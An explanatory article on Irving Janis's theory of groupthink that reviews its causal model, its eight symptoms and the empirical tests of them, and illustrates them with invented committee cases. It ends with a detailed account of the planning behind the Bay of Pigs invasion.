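# Groupthink: Janis's model of bad group decisions and the problem of explaining why they persist

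## What is groupthink, and how is it supposed to produce bad decisions?

Groupthink is a theory in social psychology about why capable groups make bad decisions. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis proposed it in 1971 and expanded it in books published in 1972 and 1982. He argued that members of a close-knit group under stress come to want agreement more than an accurate picture of their options, and so examine those options badly. Janis used the term for a particular sequence of causes that an observer could recognise by certain signs. The word entered ordinary English within a few years, and people now apply it more loosely to almost any collective mistake.

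Janis started from the decision by President John F. Kennedy and his advisers to approve a CIA plan for landing a brigade of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The invasion took place in April 1961 and failed almost at once. In *Groupthink*, the article that introduced the theory, Janis took up the question Kennedy asked afterwards: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis thought stupidity could not be the answer, because the men in the room included Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, and he ranked the group among the greatest arrays of intellectual talent in the history of American government. He was also dissatisfied with explanations based on each man's passing fear or elation, or his standing prejudices. The whole group had let the plan through, so he looked for the cause in how its members dealt with one another.

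### Where the idea came from

Janis got the idea during a seminar he gave at Yale on the psychology of small groups. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, he had been reading about the invasion and wondering how such people fell for what he called a "stupid, patchwork plan". He suggested to the seminar that the White House might have behaved much like the ordinary citizens he studied.

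Those citizens had included air crews and infantry platoons, and also some smokers who met to help one another quit. As *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies* has it, the smokers began to press one another to accept that smoking was highly addictive and that hardly anyone could stop. Janis concluded that success would have left the group with no reason to meet, and that its members had put the survival of the group ahead of quitting. (The same facts would fit a duller story, in which people who were failing to quit found it comforting to hear that nobody could.)

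These observations built on three decades of research on group dynamics, the study of how members of a group influence one another, which the psychologist Kurt Lewin had pioneered. Janis took from it the finding that members of a cohesive group strongly pressure anyone who starts to object to the consensus. He used this finding to examine whether groups make good decisions, which was an unfashionable question. His Yale colleague Victor Vroom recalled in Yale Alumni Magazine that management scholars of the time mostly praised group decisions, and that Lewin himself had stressed how much more committed people are to a decision they have helped to make.

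William H. Whyte, a journalist at *Fortune*, used the word "groupthink" before Janis did. Writing in the magazine in 1952, he used it for "a rationalized conformity", an openly argued philosophy that the group's values are right and good as well as useful. Janis did not cite Whyte. He modeled the word on "doublethink", from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and wanted it to have the same negative connotation. His meaning was quite different from Whyte's, whose conformists defend conformity as a principle, while Janis's do not notice that they are conforming. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, quote the 1975 definition from Webster's New Collegiate Dictionary, "conformity to group values and ethics", which is closer to Whyte's meaning.

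Janis defined groupthink in 1971 as the mode of thinking people fall into when concurrence-seeking, the tendency to look for agreement with one another, grows strong enough in a cohesive in-group to "override realistic appraisal" of the alternatives. By 1972 he had changed the wording slightly, and *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) quotes a version in which the striving for unanimity overrides members' *motivation* to appraise the alternatives realistically. Both versions require that the wish to agree cause the bad reasoning, so a committee that reasons badly because someone gave it false intelligence does not have groupthink, however badly things turn out.

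### The chain of causes

In 1977 Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann drew the theory as a flow chart. In the chart, conditions that exist before the group decides produce concurrence-seeking. Concurrence-seeking has eight symptoms, which lead to seven defects in how the group decides, and these defects make a successful outcome unlikely.

Aldag and Fuller describe moderate to high cohesion, meaning that members are fairly strongly attached to the group, as a necessary but not sufficient condition for groupthink. If they are right, a loose collection of strangers can decide badly but cannot fall into groupthink, while a close-knit team may or may not, depending on the other conditions. Janis thought that closeness alone need not do harm. In his view, a group with properly defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could probably decide better than any individual working alone. His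 example was Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with essentially the same advisers as for the Bay of Pigs invasion. Yet his "main principle", which he offered in the spirit of Parkinson's law (the mock-scientific rule that work expands to fill the time available), says without qualification that the danger grows with the members' amiability and esprit de corps. The two statements are consistent only if the principle compares groups that are alike in other respects.

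The next four conditions are structural faults in the organisation, which exist whatever the group is deciding. The first is insulation, which keeps the group from hearing people who might know better. The second is the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership, which lets the leader announce a preference early and argue for it. The third is the lack of norms requiring methodical procedure, so members can choose without listing the options or weighing their drawbacks. The fourth is that members have similar social backgrounds and ideologies, which makes it more likely that they will all overlook the same thing.

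The remaining condition is stress. It comes from outside when the group faces a threat of losses and has little hope of finding a better way out than the one its leader favours. Stress also arises within the group when members' self-esteem drops temporarily, which may happen because they have recently failed at something, find the present task too hard, or can't see any course that is morally right.

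Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, counts four antecedents in Janis's 1972 book: cohesion, insulation, lack of impartial leadership and lack of methodical procedure. The 1982 edition added three. Janis inferred two of them, similarity among members and high stress from external threats, from his study of the Watergate cover-up. He added low self-esteem last, though he did not find it in the Watergate case. His 1971 article had already mentioned members who "share the same set of values" and face a crisis together, but the 1982 edition made these two conditions items on a list, which a researcher could mark as present or absent.

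When enough of these conditions are present, members start to seek agreement, and the eight symptoms appear: an illusion of invulnerability, collective rationalisation, belief in the group's inherent morality, stereotypes of outsiders, direct pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest of the group. A group with these symptoms tends to make decisions badly in seven ways.

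- It surveys only a few of the alternatives, often two.
- It does not work out fully what it is trying to achieve.
- It fails to re-examine the option it prefers after learning of new risks.
- It fails to re-examine the options it has rejected, which might have hidden gains or costs that someone could reduce.
- It searches poorly for information, and in particular neglects experts within its own organisation.
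- It attends to facts that favour its choice and ignores the others.
- It makes no contingency plans.

The first list, in 1971, had six of these. The incomplete survey of objectives is the one that came later.

### Why stress would make people agree

In their 1977 book, Janis and Mann started from the individual to explain why a threatened group might seek agreement instead of searching harder for alternatives. Aldag and Fuller summarise the argument. Routine problems prompt "cold" thinking, while vital and emotionally loaded ones prompt "hot" thinking, which is prone to errors in scanning the alternatives. The stress of such a situation leads to what Janis and Mann called defensive avoidance, in which the person stops searching vigilantly, distorts the meaning of warnings, fails to notice or remember unwelcome information, and rationalises. This helps explain the condition about low hope,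 since someone who doesn't expect to find a better option has little reason to put up with the discomfort of looking for one.

Groupthink is then the same reaction in a group, which they call "a collective pattern of defensive avoidance". Being in a group adds reassurance. Janis had already proposed in 1971 that the symptoms are a mutual effort to maintain self-esteem and emotional calm. A shared sense of invulnerability, for example, lowers anxiety about a risk, and a shared belief in the group's morality helps members avoid guilt. Agreement is the most important source of reassurance, because when people who respect one another all hold the same view, each takes the unanimity as evidence that the view is true. Open disagreement removes that evidence, so each member must face the possibility of a serious error and find out for himself how large the risks are. Janis argued that members who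 half sense this emphasize the points they agree on and keep their differences from surfacing. In doing so, they avoid the inquiry that a sound decision needs, which is how the emotion leads to the seven defects.

Janis thought the effect reinforced itself when a policy was cruel, so that the harsher the policy, the more zealously the members who made it clung to their consensus. Yale Alumni Magazine quotes him as saying that a member who faces a moral dilemma depends more than ever on the group for "his self-image as a decent human being", and so has a stronger motive to preserve its unity.

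Janis conceded that concurrence-seeking has some value, because it helps give people the morale they need to make frightening decisions. He also admitted that the search for an explanation had led him into a "quagmire", and he presented his account as a belief. He inferred what Kennedy's advisers felt from documents and memoirs, guided by findings from other groups. Nobody had measured their anxiety, so the evidence for the emotional part of the theory is weaker than the evidence for his description of what people did and said in the meetings.

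### Silence and belief

A member can go along with a group while privately doubting it, which psychologists call compliance, or can come to believe sincerely what the group believes, which they call internalisation. The two may look the same from outside. Janis thought groupthink was mainly internalisation, which differs from the usual picture of a dissenter too frightened to speak.

Janis cited several studies in which people who felt more accepted by their group conformed *less* openly to its norms. This fits the idea that fear keeps people quiet, since someone who is sure the others like them has little to lose by annoying them. Cohesion should therefore reduce the silence that comes from fear. But it should also strengthen each member's inner reluctance to cause disunity, which Janis wrote inclines a member to believe in the soundness of whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Members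 then don't have to suppress their criticisms, because the criticisms either never form or seem unimportant. The theory works only if this rise in sincere agreement outweighs the fall in fearful silence, and Janis gave no measurement of either.

Janis's own list of symptoms seems to conflict with this. Direct pressure on dissenters requires that some members still dissent. Self-censorship, as he described it, covers both people who keep quiet about their misgivings and people who talk themselves out of them, and the first group is merely complying. Schlesinger put his objections to the invasion in a memorandum to Kennedy and then said little in the meetings, which suggests he still had doubts. Esser reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 with this distinction in mind. Of the six decisions he counted as groupthink, McCauley found compliance in two, the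 Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, and internalisation in the other four. Esser calls this a major extension of the theory, but it also partly corrects it, since the Bay of Pigs was the case that had prompted the theory.

### One committee from start to finish

Suppose five managers run a company whose ferries serve a string of islands. They have worked together for twelve years and are fond of one another and proud of the firm. All came up through the operations department. They want to keep their plans from competitors, so they have told nobody else, not even the company's own engineers. Ruth, the managing director, opens every meeting with her own view, and the company has no set way of comparing investments.

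In March a rival announces a faster service for the summer. The five are already discouraged, because the booking system they launched last year collapsed in its first week, and every way they can think of to save money would cut the winter sailings that islanders need to reach the hospital. Ruth proposes buying three second-hand catamarans, and nobody has a better idea.

Tom, who is in charge of maintenance, mentions that he has read that boats of this class handle badly in a heavy swell. Someone remarks that Tom said the same about the last boats, and everyone laughs, Tom included. By the end of the hour he has reminded himself that the seller's survey was clean and that these colleagues have come through worse, and he votes in favour and means it. Anna, the head of finance, thinks the fuel estimate is far too low, but she takes the others' silence for confidence and votes in favour despite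 her doubts. Ruth's deputy has an email from a harbour master who doubts that the island quays can take the new boats, but he doesn't mention it at the meeting because he thinks Ruth has enough to worry about.

Tom has internalised the decision and Anna has complied with it, but the minutes show the same vote for both. The five discussed only the purchase and, for ten minutes, a lease. They never settled whether they wanted speed, reliability or cheaper fares. They did not reconsider the purchase after Tom's remark, and they never went back to the lease. Nobody telephoned the engineers. They read the seller's survey closely but skimmed the accident reports, and they have no plan for the weeks when the catamarans cannot sail.

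The boats may still do well if the winter is calm and the rival blunders. The last step in Janis's model is only a lower probability of success, so the result alone would not show whether the managers had decided well or whether groupthink had affected them.

### How much of the model must be present?

Whether the ferry managers count as a case of groupthink depends on how much of the chain a case must include. The story has all seven antecedents, all seven defects, and six of the eight symptoms. The other two symptoms are missing because nobody in the room dwells on the company's virtue or despises the rival.

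On a strong reading of the theory, practically every element must be present for a case to count as groupthink. Janis took this position towards the end of his life. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, quotes a 1989 passage in which Janis wrote that finding a few of the eight symptoms is not enough, and that an investigator has to see whether "practically all the symptoms were manifested", together with the antecedent conditions and the expected defects. With seven antecedents, eight symptoms and seven defects, there are twenty-two things to look for. The word "practically" allows for some to be missing, so the ferry company might or might not qualify.

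On a weak reading, a group needs to show only some of the symptoms to count as a case of groupthink. Readers may have taken this from Janis's first article because it illustrated the theory with single scenes. Before Pearl Harbor, for example, Admiral Kimmel joked with his intelligence chief about the Japanese aircraft carriers that the Navy had lost track of, and Janis called such shared laughter at a danger signal a characteristic manifestation of groupthink. But he also wrote that all in-groups may show one symptom or another from time to time without much harm, and he reserved his warning for groups that often show most or all of them. Readers who forget this qualification will see groupthink in too many groups.

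Turner and Pratkanis draw finer distinctions, considering only the antecedents. On a strict interpretation, groupthink occurs only when all of them are present. On an additive one, it grows more pronounced as more of them are present. They knew of no published study that supported either. They thought the evidence better fitted a third interpretation, called liberal or particularistic, in which the result depends on the particular set of conditions a group faces. That may be true, but the theory predicts much less until someone can say in advance which sets produce which results. Working this out would be laborious, because seven conditions give 128 combinations even if each is treated as only present or absent. Turner and Pratkanis give the number of variables as one reason so few people had run experiments.

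Aldag objects to the weaker usages on other grounds. If groupthink means only that people rely too much on agreement, psychologists knew about it long before Janis. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s had shown people giving way to a majority even against obvious facts. If it means whatever went on in a group before a bad outcome, it explains nothing, because every bad outcome would then involve groupthink by definition. Aldag holds Janis to the strong version, and adds that Janis meant it for "hot" decisions under severe threat and did not claim the wide range of uses others have found for it. Janis was less careful on this last point than Aldag allows, since he thought in 1971 that the same symptoms could turn up in companies, and wherever else a small, close-knit group is in charge.

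## What are the eight symptoms, and do they form one syndrome?

Janis later sorted the eight symptoms into overestimating the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure toward uniformity. Groupthink is hard to recognise by these signs because each symptom has an innocent counterpart that can look the same in the minutes of a meeting. A group may be confident because it is good at its job, or quiet because everyone agrees. Janis called two of the symptoms illusions, so to identify those, an observer has to find out what was true as well as what the members believed.

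### Overestimating the group

An illusion of invulnerability is a shared feeling that nothing very bad can happen to the group. According to Janis, it makes members willing to take extraordinary risks. He found it among President Lyndon Johnson's advisers on Vietnam. One of them, Bill Moyers, recalled an unspoken confidence that in a real confrontation "the other people would fold". Janis thought the most poignant example was a joke about the missing Japanese carriers by Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet. Kimmel asked his intelligence officer whether the carriers could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland beside Honolulu, without the officer knowing.

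The intelligence officer, Captain Edwin Layton, gave a more sober account of this exchange, with no laughter, to the Joint Committee of Congress that investigated the attack. He had given Kimmel a list of Japanese fleet positions, probably on 2 December 1941, and had left out two carrier divisions because neither had appeared in radio traffic for at least fifteen days. Layton thought Kimmel made the Diamond Head remark to stress that Layton did not know where the carriers were, and he answered that he hoped someone would have sighted them by then. Kimmel had also underlined a sentence in the intelligence summary of 1 December that described an early change of Japanese radio call signs as a step towards large-scale operations.

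Layton said the silence had not alarmed him more because ships in home waters used low-power radio that the Americans could not pick up, and because the carriers had gone just as quiet in July, when they stayed at home while Japan moved into French Indochina. That precedent made him confident, but it was misleading. However, the *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), a Pentagon review, notes that Kimmel did not tell General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, that the carriers were missing. Kimmel might have told him if he had taken the news seriously, although Layton testified that strict rules limited who could see radio intelligence.

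An observer who calls a group's confidence an illusion needs evidence that a warning reached the group, that members had reason to take it seriously at the time, and that they dismissed it. The disaster alone is not enough, because even an alert group can be surprised. Layton had analysts examine 72 American carrier raids from later in the war, and they found that 21 achieved complete surprise and 32 partial surprise, even though the enemy was watching for them.

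Belief in the group's inherent morality is harder to see. Members assume they are good people with good aims, so they don't examine the ethics of what they are about to do. Janis admitted that the evidence usually consists of things nobody said. His Vietnam example is the Tuesday lunches at which Johnson and his advisers chose bombing targets in 1966. They rated each target on its military value, the risk to American aircraft and pilots, the danger of drawing in other countries, and the danger of heavy civilian casualties, and then averaged the ratings. Janis suspected, on what he called scant evidence, that this routine made them feel morally justified because it took civilian deaths into account.

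Thomson (1968) witnessed the planning during five years as an East Asia specialist in the State Department and the White House, and Janis relied on his account, *How Could Vietnam Happen?* Thomson described something different, a "bureaucratic detachment" in which officials in quiet, carpeted rooms discussed bombing in a vocabulary that hid what it did. One assistant secretary settled how heavy the attacks should be by recommending "mainly violins", with occasional brass. People who talk like this may be sure of their own virtue, or they may not be thinking about virtue at all. A group may also leave ethics unmentioned because it settled the moral question earlier, or because the decision doesn't raise one. The clearest evidence that members took their own morality for granted would be a moral objection that someone raised and the others didn't answer.

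### Closed-mindedness

In collective rationalisation, members together make up reasons to discount warnings and bad news, so they don't have to reconsider. Janis's example comes from late 1964, before the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Some planners predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring the North Vietnamese to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if they didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would be enough.

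Thomson, who tells the same story, calls it wishful thinking. That seems the better name, because the bombing had not begun and there was no failure yet to explain away. He admits to wishful thinking himself. Through 1965 and 1966, he and others who disliked the escalation kept hoping that a peace conference was at most six months away, because the war "simply can't go on". So both supporters and doubters of the war made hopeful forecasts.

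Janis has a stronger case in his account of later events, when the advisers responded to each setback by agreeing that slightly more effort, such as heavier bombing, would prove them right. Some of his evidence concerns only one adviser, Walt Rostow. Townsend Hoopes, a former acting secretary of the Air Force, singled Rostow out for his talent for "instant rationalization", but this is a group symptom only if the others accepted Rostow's rationalizations. An observer would want a recorded prediction, evidence that it failed, and a new reason for continuing that nobody had mentioned before the failure. Even then, the new reason may be a good one. A doctor who doubles a dose that has had no effect may be following sound practice, and it would help to know whether she had said in advance how much she would try before changing the treatment.

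The other symptom in this family is a stereotyped view of opponents as too evil to negotiate with or too weak and stupid to resist. Janis writes that the Navy commanders in Hawaii pictured Japan as a midget that would never dare to strike a giant. His example from Johnson's circle is the domino theory, the idea that if one Asian country fell to Communism, its neighbours would follow. Members held this idea so firmly that an adviser could hardly introduce a subtler view.

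But the domino theory was older than Johnson's circle. Thomson says that the Kennedy administration inherited it from the 1950s, and he blames ignorance of Asian history. The State Department's Far Eastern bureau had lost its best China experts in the purges of the McCarthy era. If Thomson is right, the members already held the stereotype when they joined the group, and their wish to agree may at most have helped preserve it. A low opinion of an opponent can also be correct, or a reasonable reading of poor evidence. The symptom requires more, such as members passing up a chance to check their opinion. Janis thought Kimmel's group had done this, because they never tried to see the situation as Japan's leaders would have.

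### Pressure toward uniformity

Members apply direct pressure when they make it clear to a doubter that loyal colleagues do not talk that way. Janis's example from Vietnam is the "domestication" of dissenters, a phrase he took from Thomson. Janis says the group made a dissenter feel at home as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and did not question the assumptions behind earlier decisions. Moyers was one of these dissenters, and Johnson greeted him at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

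Thomson's original account is gentler and less certain. He wrote only that the President "is said to have" greeted Moyers this way, and he called the greeting affectionate. He thought domestication satisfied both the dissenter's wish to stay in the club and the other members' wish for a clear conscience. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and made the case against the war from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball then felt he had fought for what was right, and that everyone else felt they had given the case a full hearing. Thomson himself enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove". He also allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet.

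A teasing nickname for a doubter may mean only that people who disagree get on well. To count it as pressure, an observer would have to see the doubter drop or soften an objection after the teasing, even though nobody had answered it. Domestication, in which the group hears a dissenter out and then ignores him, is awkward for the theory in another way, because the dissenter is not silent and his colleagues can hardly believe they are unanimous.

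Janis illustrates the last three symptoms only from the Bay of Pigs, so an invented case makes it easier to see how they work. Suppose the seven trustees of a town museum are about to vote on selling its warehouse and moving the stored collection into the basement. Helen, a retired surveyor, thinks the basement will flood. She says so in an email to her brother the night before, but at the meeting she says nothing, because the others all seem pleased with the plan and she doesn't want to be the one who spoils it. This is self-censorship. An observer would need evidence like the email to recognize it, because the minutes would show the same silence from a trustee who had read the drainage report and was satisfied.

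The email would not show why Helen kept quiet. Thomson describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials give way on one issue to keep their influence for later ones. Helen might be saving her influence for next month's vote on the director's contract. She would then be protecting her own standing, whereas the self-censorship Janis had in mind comes from reluctance to disturb the group.

Three other trustees share Helen's doubt and also say nothing. Everyone takes silence for consent, and the plan passes by seven votes to none. The trustees now have an illusion of unanimity, a false belief that they all agree. An observer can't establish this from the vote alone, but must learn what each trustee thought of the plan and what each believed the others thought. Thomson describes a possible case from Vietnam. In the summer of 1964 Johnson asked for a wide range of options. His advisers presented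 bombing alongside two alternatives that Thomson calls phony, so the President faced unanimous advice. Some of the advisers may not have truly agreed. The following January, one of the administration's highest officials privately told Thomson not to worry about air strikes, because a new government in Saigon would politely ask the Americans to leave before the strikes could begin.

The museum's secretary becomes a mindguard if she leaves an insurer's letter about damp out of the trustees' papers because it would upset everyone just before the vote. If she missed its importance among forty letters that week, she only made a mistake. An observer must therefore show that she understood the letter and held it back to protect the group's peace of mind, not just that the trustees never saw it. Thomson saw information fail to arrive in Washington for more ordinary reasons. The more sensitive an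 issue became, the higher it rose and the more completely overworked generalists replaced the experts. In a crisis, officials thought the briefing papers too secret even for specialists to review.

### How one symptom produces another

The strongest link among the eight symptoms is from self-censorship to the illusion of unanimity. Four of the museum's seven trustees have doubts but keep quiet, so each doubter counts six supporters when there are only three. Janis wrote that the illusion results partly from self-censorship, and that members add to it by assuming that anyone who stays silent fully agrees with the others.

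The illusion can then produce more silence. Helen has better reason to distrust her own judgement when six people seem to disagree with her than when three do, and she may keep quiet at the next meeting too. Pressure on a single member can start this process, because the others see what happened to him and keep quiet without being told. A group that thinks it is unanimous will probably also feel safer, and the safer it feels, the less harm the secretary sees in leaving out a letter. The group then never learns the fact that might have made one of the doubters speak. These further links are plausible, but Janis offered less argument for them.

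Szanto (2017), in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, describes a similar loop involving emotions. He argues that a group's influence can lead members to misread their own feelings. This distorts how the group as a whole manages emotion, which in turn strengthens each member's tendency to believe things against their own better reasons. For example, Helen might mistake her alarm about the basement for ordinary nerves, and her outward calm would then reassure the others. Szanto, a philosopher, explains how such a loop is possible, using a smokers' therapy group as his main example, but he did not measure one.

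### Do the eight belong together?

If the symptoms produce one another, or all come from the same wish to agree, a group that has one should tend to have the rest. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which measures rise and fall together across many cases and how few underlying factors could explain the pattern. In the simplest version of a single syndrome, one factor would account for all eight symptoms.

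Montanari and Moorhead (1989) built questionnaire scales for all eight symptoms, all seven defects and three of the antecedents. Aldag and Fuller trace the work to an earlier paper by the same researchers, who surveyed business students after they had competed in teams in a management simulation. With 61 cases, factor analysis reduced the eight symptoms to five and the seven defects to three. Montanari and Moorhead concluded that Janis's scheme, when turned into questionnaire items, "lacks sufficient stability".

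This counts against Janis's list, but it is weaker evidence about whether the symptoms form one syndrome. Some symptoms merged, as one would expect if they were aspects of the same thing, but the five that remained separate suggest otherwise. Factors from so small a sample also tend to change when someone repeats the study. The researchers had too few cases to analyse all the variables together, so they analysed the antecedents, symptoms and defects as three separate lists. They therefore could not test whether a symptom such as collective rationalisation is distinct from a defect such as ignoring unfavourable facts. Aldag and Fuller wrote in 1993 that nobody had yet done the full analysis, and that support for the groupings came from anecdote and intuitive appeal.

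Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations about a crisis each team had been through in the past year. The questionnaire had one item for each of six symptoms and left out stereotypes and mindguards. Answers to the six items were only weakly related, with a reliability of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the answers rise and fall together and 0.7 is usually acceptable.

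Factor analysis showed why. Pressure on dissenters, rationalisation and self-censorship formed one group, which Choi and Kim called concurrence seeking. Morality, unanimity and invulnerability formed another, which they called group identity. Teams with more concurrence seeking reported more defects in their decision-making (correlation 0.44), as Janis would predict, but teams with more group identity reported fewer defects (−0.41) and better performance (0.47). Choi and Kim concluded that groupthink might be a mixture of two or three processes.

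The wording of the questions suggests another explanation. Choi and Kim measured the illusion of unanimity with the item "All members completely agreed to the selected solution", and invulnerability by asking whether the team had been confident of producing high-quality solutions. A competent team that really did agree would say yes to both, so the second factor may well reflect real agreement and justified confidence rather than illusions. The members also answered after the crisis was over, and Choi and Kim acknowledge that success could have led them to remember more confidence and unity than there had been. Asking members at all is a further problem, because someone who knows that most colleagues held back their objections can't sensibly report that everyone completely agreed. The same person is therefore unlikely to report both self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity, the two symptoms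 that Janis tied most closely together.

Outside judges might do better. In *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams*, Riskin, Riskin and colleagues (2022) had three paediatricians watch videos of 24 neonatal intensive care teams, each a doctor and two nurses, treating a simulated premature baby with a life-threatening illness. Each judge separately scored every team from 1 to 5 on seven of Janis's eight symptoms. The researchers left out stereotypes because the teams had no outside opponents. The judges also scored seven signs of "polythink", the opposite failing, in which a group has so many conflicting views that it struggles to decide. The table shows how closely the judges agreed on each groupthink symptom (1 would be perfect) and what share of the variation in its scores a single groupthink factor explained.

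| Symptom | Agreement between judges | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pressure on doubters | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Overconfidence (invulnerability) | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Collective rationalisation | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Self-censorship | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Mindguards | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Illusion of unanimity | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Belief in the group's morality | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The seven items had a reliability of 0.68, far higher than that of Choi and Kim's six, and the researchers judged that a model with one groupthink factor and one polythink factor fitted well. This is the best recent evidence for treating the symptoms as a set. Some of the coherence could come from the judges, though, since a judge's general impression of a team tends to affect every score. Even so, the common factor explains less than half of the variation in any symptom, and almost none in unanimity and morality. The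 weak result for unanimity may reflect poor measurement, because the judges hardly agreed about it, as might be expected when a video doesn't show what people think their colleagues believe. Riskin and colleagues do not report trying a model that splits the groupthink items in two, which would have tested Choi and Kim's finding directly.

They also object to the word "symptom" because it implies a single underlying condition, as a rash and a fever imply measles, and they say there is no empirical evidence that groupthink is one. In their view, a group has a collection of practices, some good and some bad, that need not occur together, and the label "groupthink" makes them seem like one thing. Their own scoring shows how hard it is to reduce these practices to a single number. They subtracted each team's groupthink score from its polythink score and treated a result near zero as balanced,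 so a team with severe forms of both failings would look as healthy as a team with neither.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a syndrome doesn't require every symptom. Esser reports that he and a colleague, Lindoerfer, argued in 1989 that the overall pattern of antecedents and symptoms identifies groupthink, even when some elements are missing. Psychiatrists can similarly diagnose major depression in a patient who has five of nine listed symptoms, provided that one of the five is low mood or loss of interest. But that rule specifies how many symptoms are enough and which matter most, and the pattern argument, as Esser reports it, specifies neither. A rule for groupthink might start by giving more weight to self-censorship and mindguards. Aldag and Fuller argue that these do more to set groupthink apart than belief that a decision is right and pressure to reach consensus, which are common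 in groups of all kinds.

Even if the symptoms reliably occurred together, that would not prove that one condition causes them all. If self-censorship creates the illusion of unanimity, and the illusion encourages more self-censorship, the two will occur together without a common cause. Researchers have also not agreed on where the symptoms belong in the chain of causes. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), a quantitative study that built on earlier work on Cold War crises, lists overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity among the antecedents of faulty decisions, alongside a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedure. In Janis's chart, the problems with leadership and procedure come first and help to produce the symptoms.

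The symptoms are also of little use as a pattern if observers disagree about which ones a group showed. In Esser's review, two analyses of the Watergate cover-up differ on three of the eight symptoms. Bertram Raven found all of them except rationalisation and stereotypes, and Janis found all of them except belief in the group's morality. Two studies of the Challenger space shuttle disaster relied mainly on the same official report, but one found all eight symptoms and the other found five. Turner and Pratkanis partly blame the theory, which doesn't specify how to turn its concepts into things a researcher can observe.

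In their 1986 study of a dispute at Kent State University, Hensley and Griffin tried to make the coding stricter. They required at least two examples of each symptom, refused to count the same example towards more than one, and discarded evidence from any source whose validity another source had questioned. Janis's first article would not have met this standard, because it counts some examples towards two symptoms. Janis treats Schlesinger's silence about the Bay of Pigs as evidence of both self-censorship and belief in the group's morality, and the Hawaii commanders' conviction that Japan would not dare to attack as both a rationalisation and a stereotype.

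## Does the Bay of Pigs fit the model?

Janis built his theory around the Bay of Pigs, so that case should fit the theory better than any other. When he wrote, many of the government's records were still secret. Officials have since released planning papers, notes of White House meetings and records of the inquiries that followed the defeat, so readers can now compare what Kennedy's advisers wrote at the time with the state of mind Janis attributed to them.

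### From Eisenhower's plan to the landing

President Dwight Eisenhower approved the project on 17 March 1960, a little over a year after Fidel Castro took power in Cuba. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, later investigated it and reported in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961) that the agency first planned to organise Cuban exiles politically, broadcast propaganda, build an intelligence network inside Cuba and train a small force abroad to lead guerrillas there. The agency estimated the cost at $4.4 million and intended to hide the US government's role.

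Meanwhile, Castro was receiving arms from the Soviet bloc and tightening his security, and the CIA's first air drop to the resistance ended in the capture and execution of an agent. In November 1960 the officers running the project switched from a slow guerrilla campaign to a conventional landing, which they hoped would shock the country into an uprising. Eisenhower told them to continue, but he left office without approving a landing plan, and Kennedy inherited a partly trained force.

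Kennedy had his first briefing on the plan as President on 28 January 1961, eight days after his inauguration. According to a chronology published online by the A-Mark Foundation, those present included Secretary of State Rusk, Secretary of Defense McNamara, national security adviser Bundy, CIA director Allen Dulles, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The CIA proposed to land the exiles near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast. They would hold a beachhead and attract volunteers, and if the Cuban army drove them out, they could retreat to the nearby Escambray Mountains and fight as guerrillas. Kennedy asked for a military review.

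On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave McNamara a "favorable assessment" of the landing itself. They warned that the supply arrangements were "marginal at best", and that without a popular uprising or large reinforcements the Cuban army could eventually crush the beachhead. They gave the plan as a whole "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011), General David Gray, who presented the staff's review, had agreed on the word "fair" with his superior, General Earle Wheeler. When Wheeler wanted something more exact, Gray put the odds at thirty in favour and seventy against. The Chiefs did not give McNamara those figures, and Poole thinks McNamara very likely did not realise that "fair" meant probable failure.

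Kennedy's main objection was that the landing would look too American. On 11 March he said he was willing to take the chance but could not endorse a plan that would "put us in so openly", and he asked for a quiet landing, preferably at night. By 15 March the CIA had three alternatives. The one Kennedy took up landed the exiles at the Bay of Pigs, on the swampy Zapata peninsula 80 miles west of Trinidad. The site had an airfield, so the exiles' bombers could appear to be flying from Cuban soil. After a twenty-minute briefing, the Chiefs approved their staff's evaluations, which rated Zapata the best of the three but less likely to succeed than the original Trinidad plan. McNamara misread this as a preference for Zapata over Trinidad.

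The reviews went on for another month. On 16 March Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told Kennedy that the chance of success was about 50 per cent. Before a large meeting on 4 April, Lemnitzer argued to Thomas Mann, an assistant secretary of state, that Zapata was a poor site. Mann answered that the President had already decided, so Lemnitzer did not raise the objection with Kennedy. At the meeting Rusk spoke against the plan and McNamara approved of it in general terms. At the next full discussion two days later, Rusk called the plan as good as could be devised, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

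By then the military was trying to hide the American role in the invasion. On 7 April, in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Lemnitzer (1961) ordered the destroyers protecting the exiles' ships to keep their distance by day, so that the United States "may plausibly deny participation". On 12 April Kennedy told reporters that American forces would not intervene in Cuba under any circumstances.

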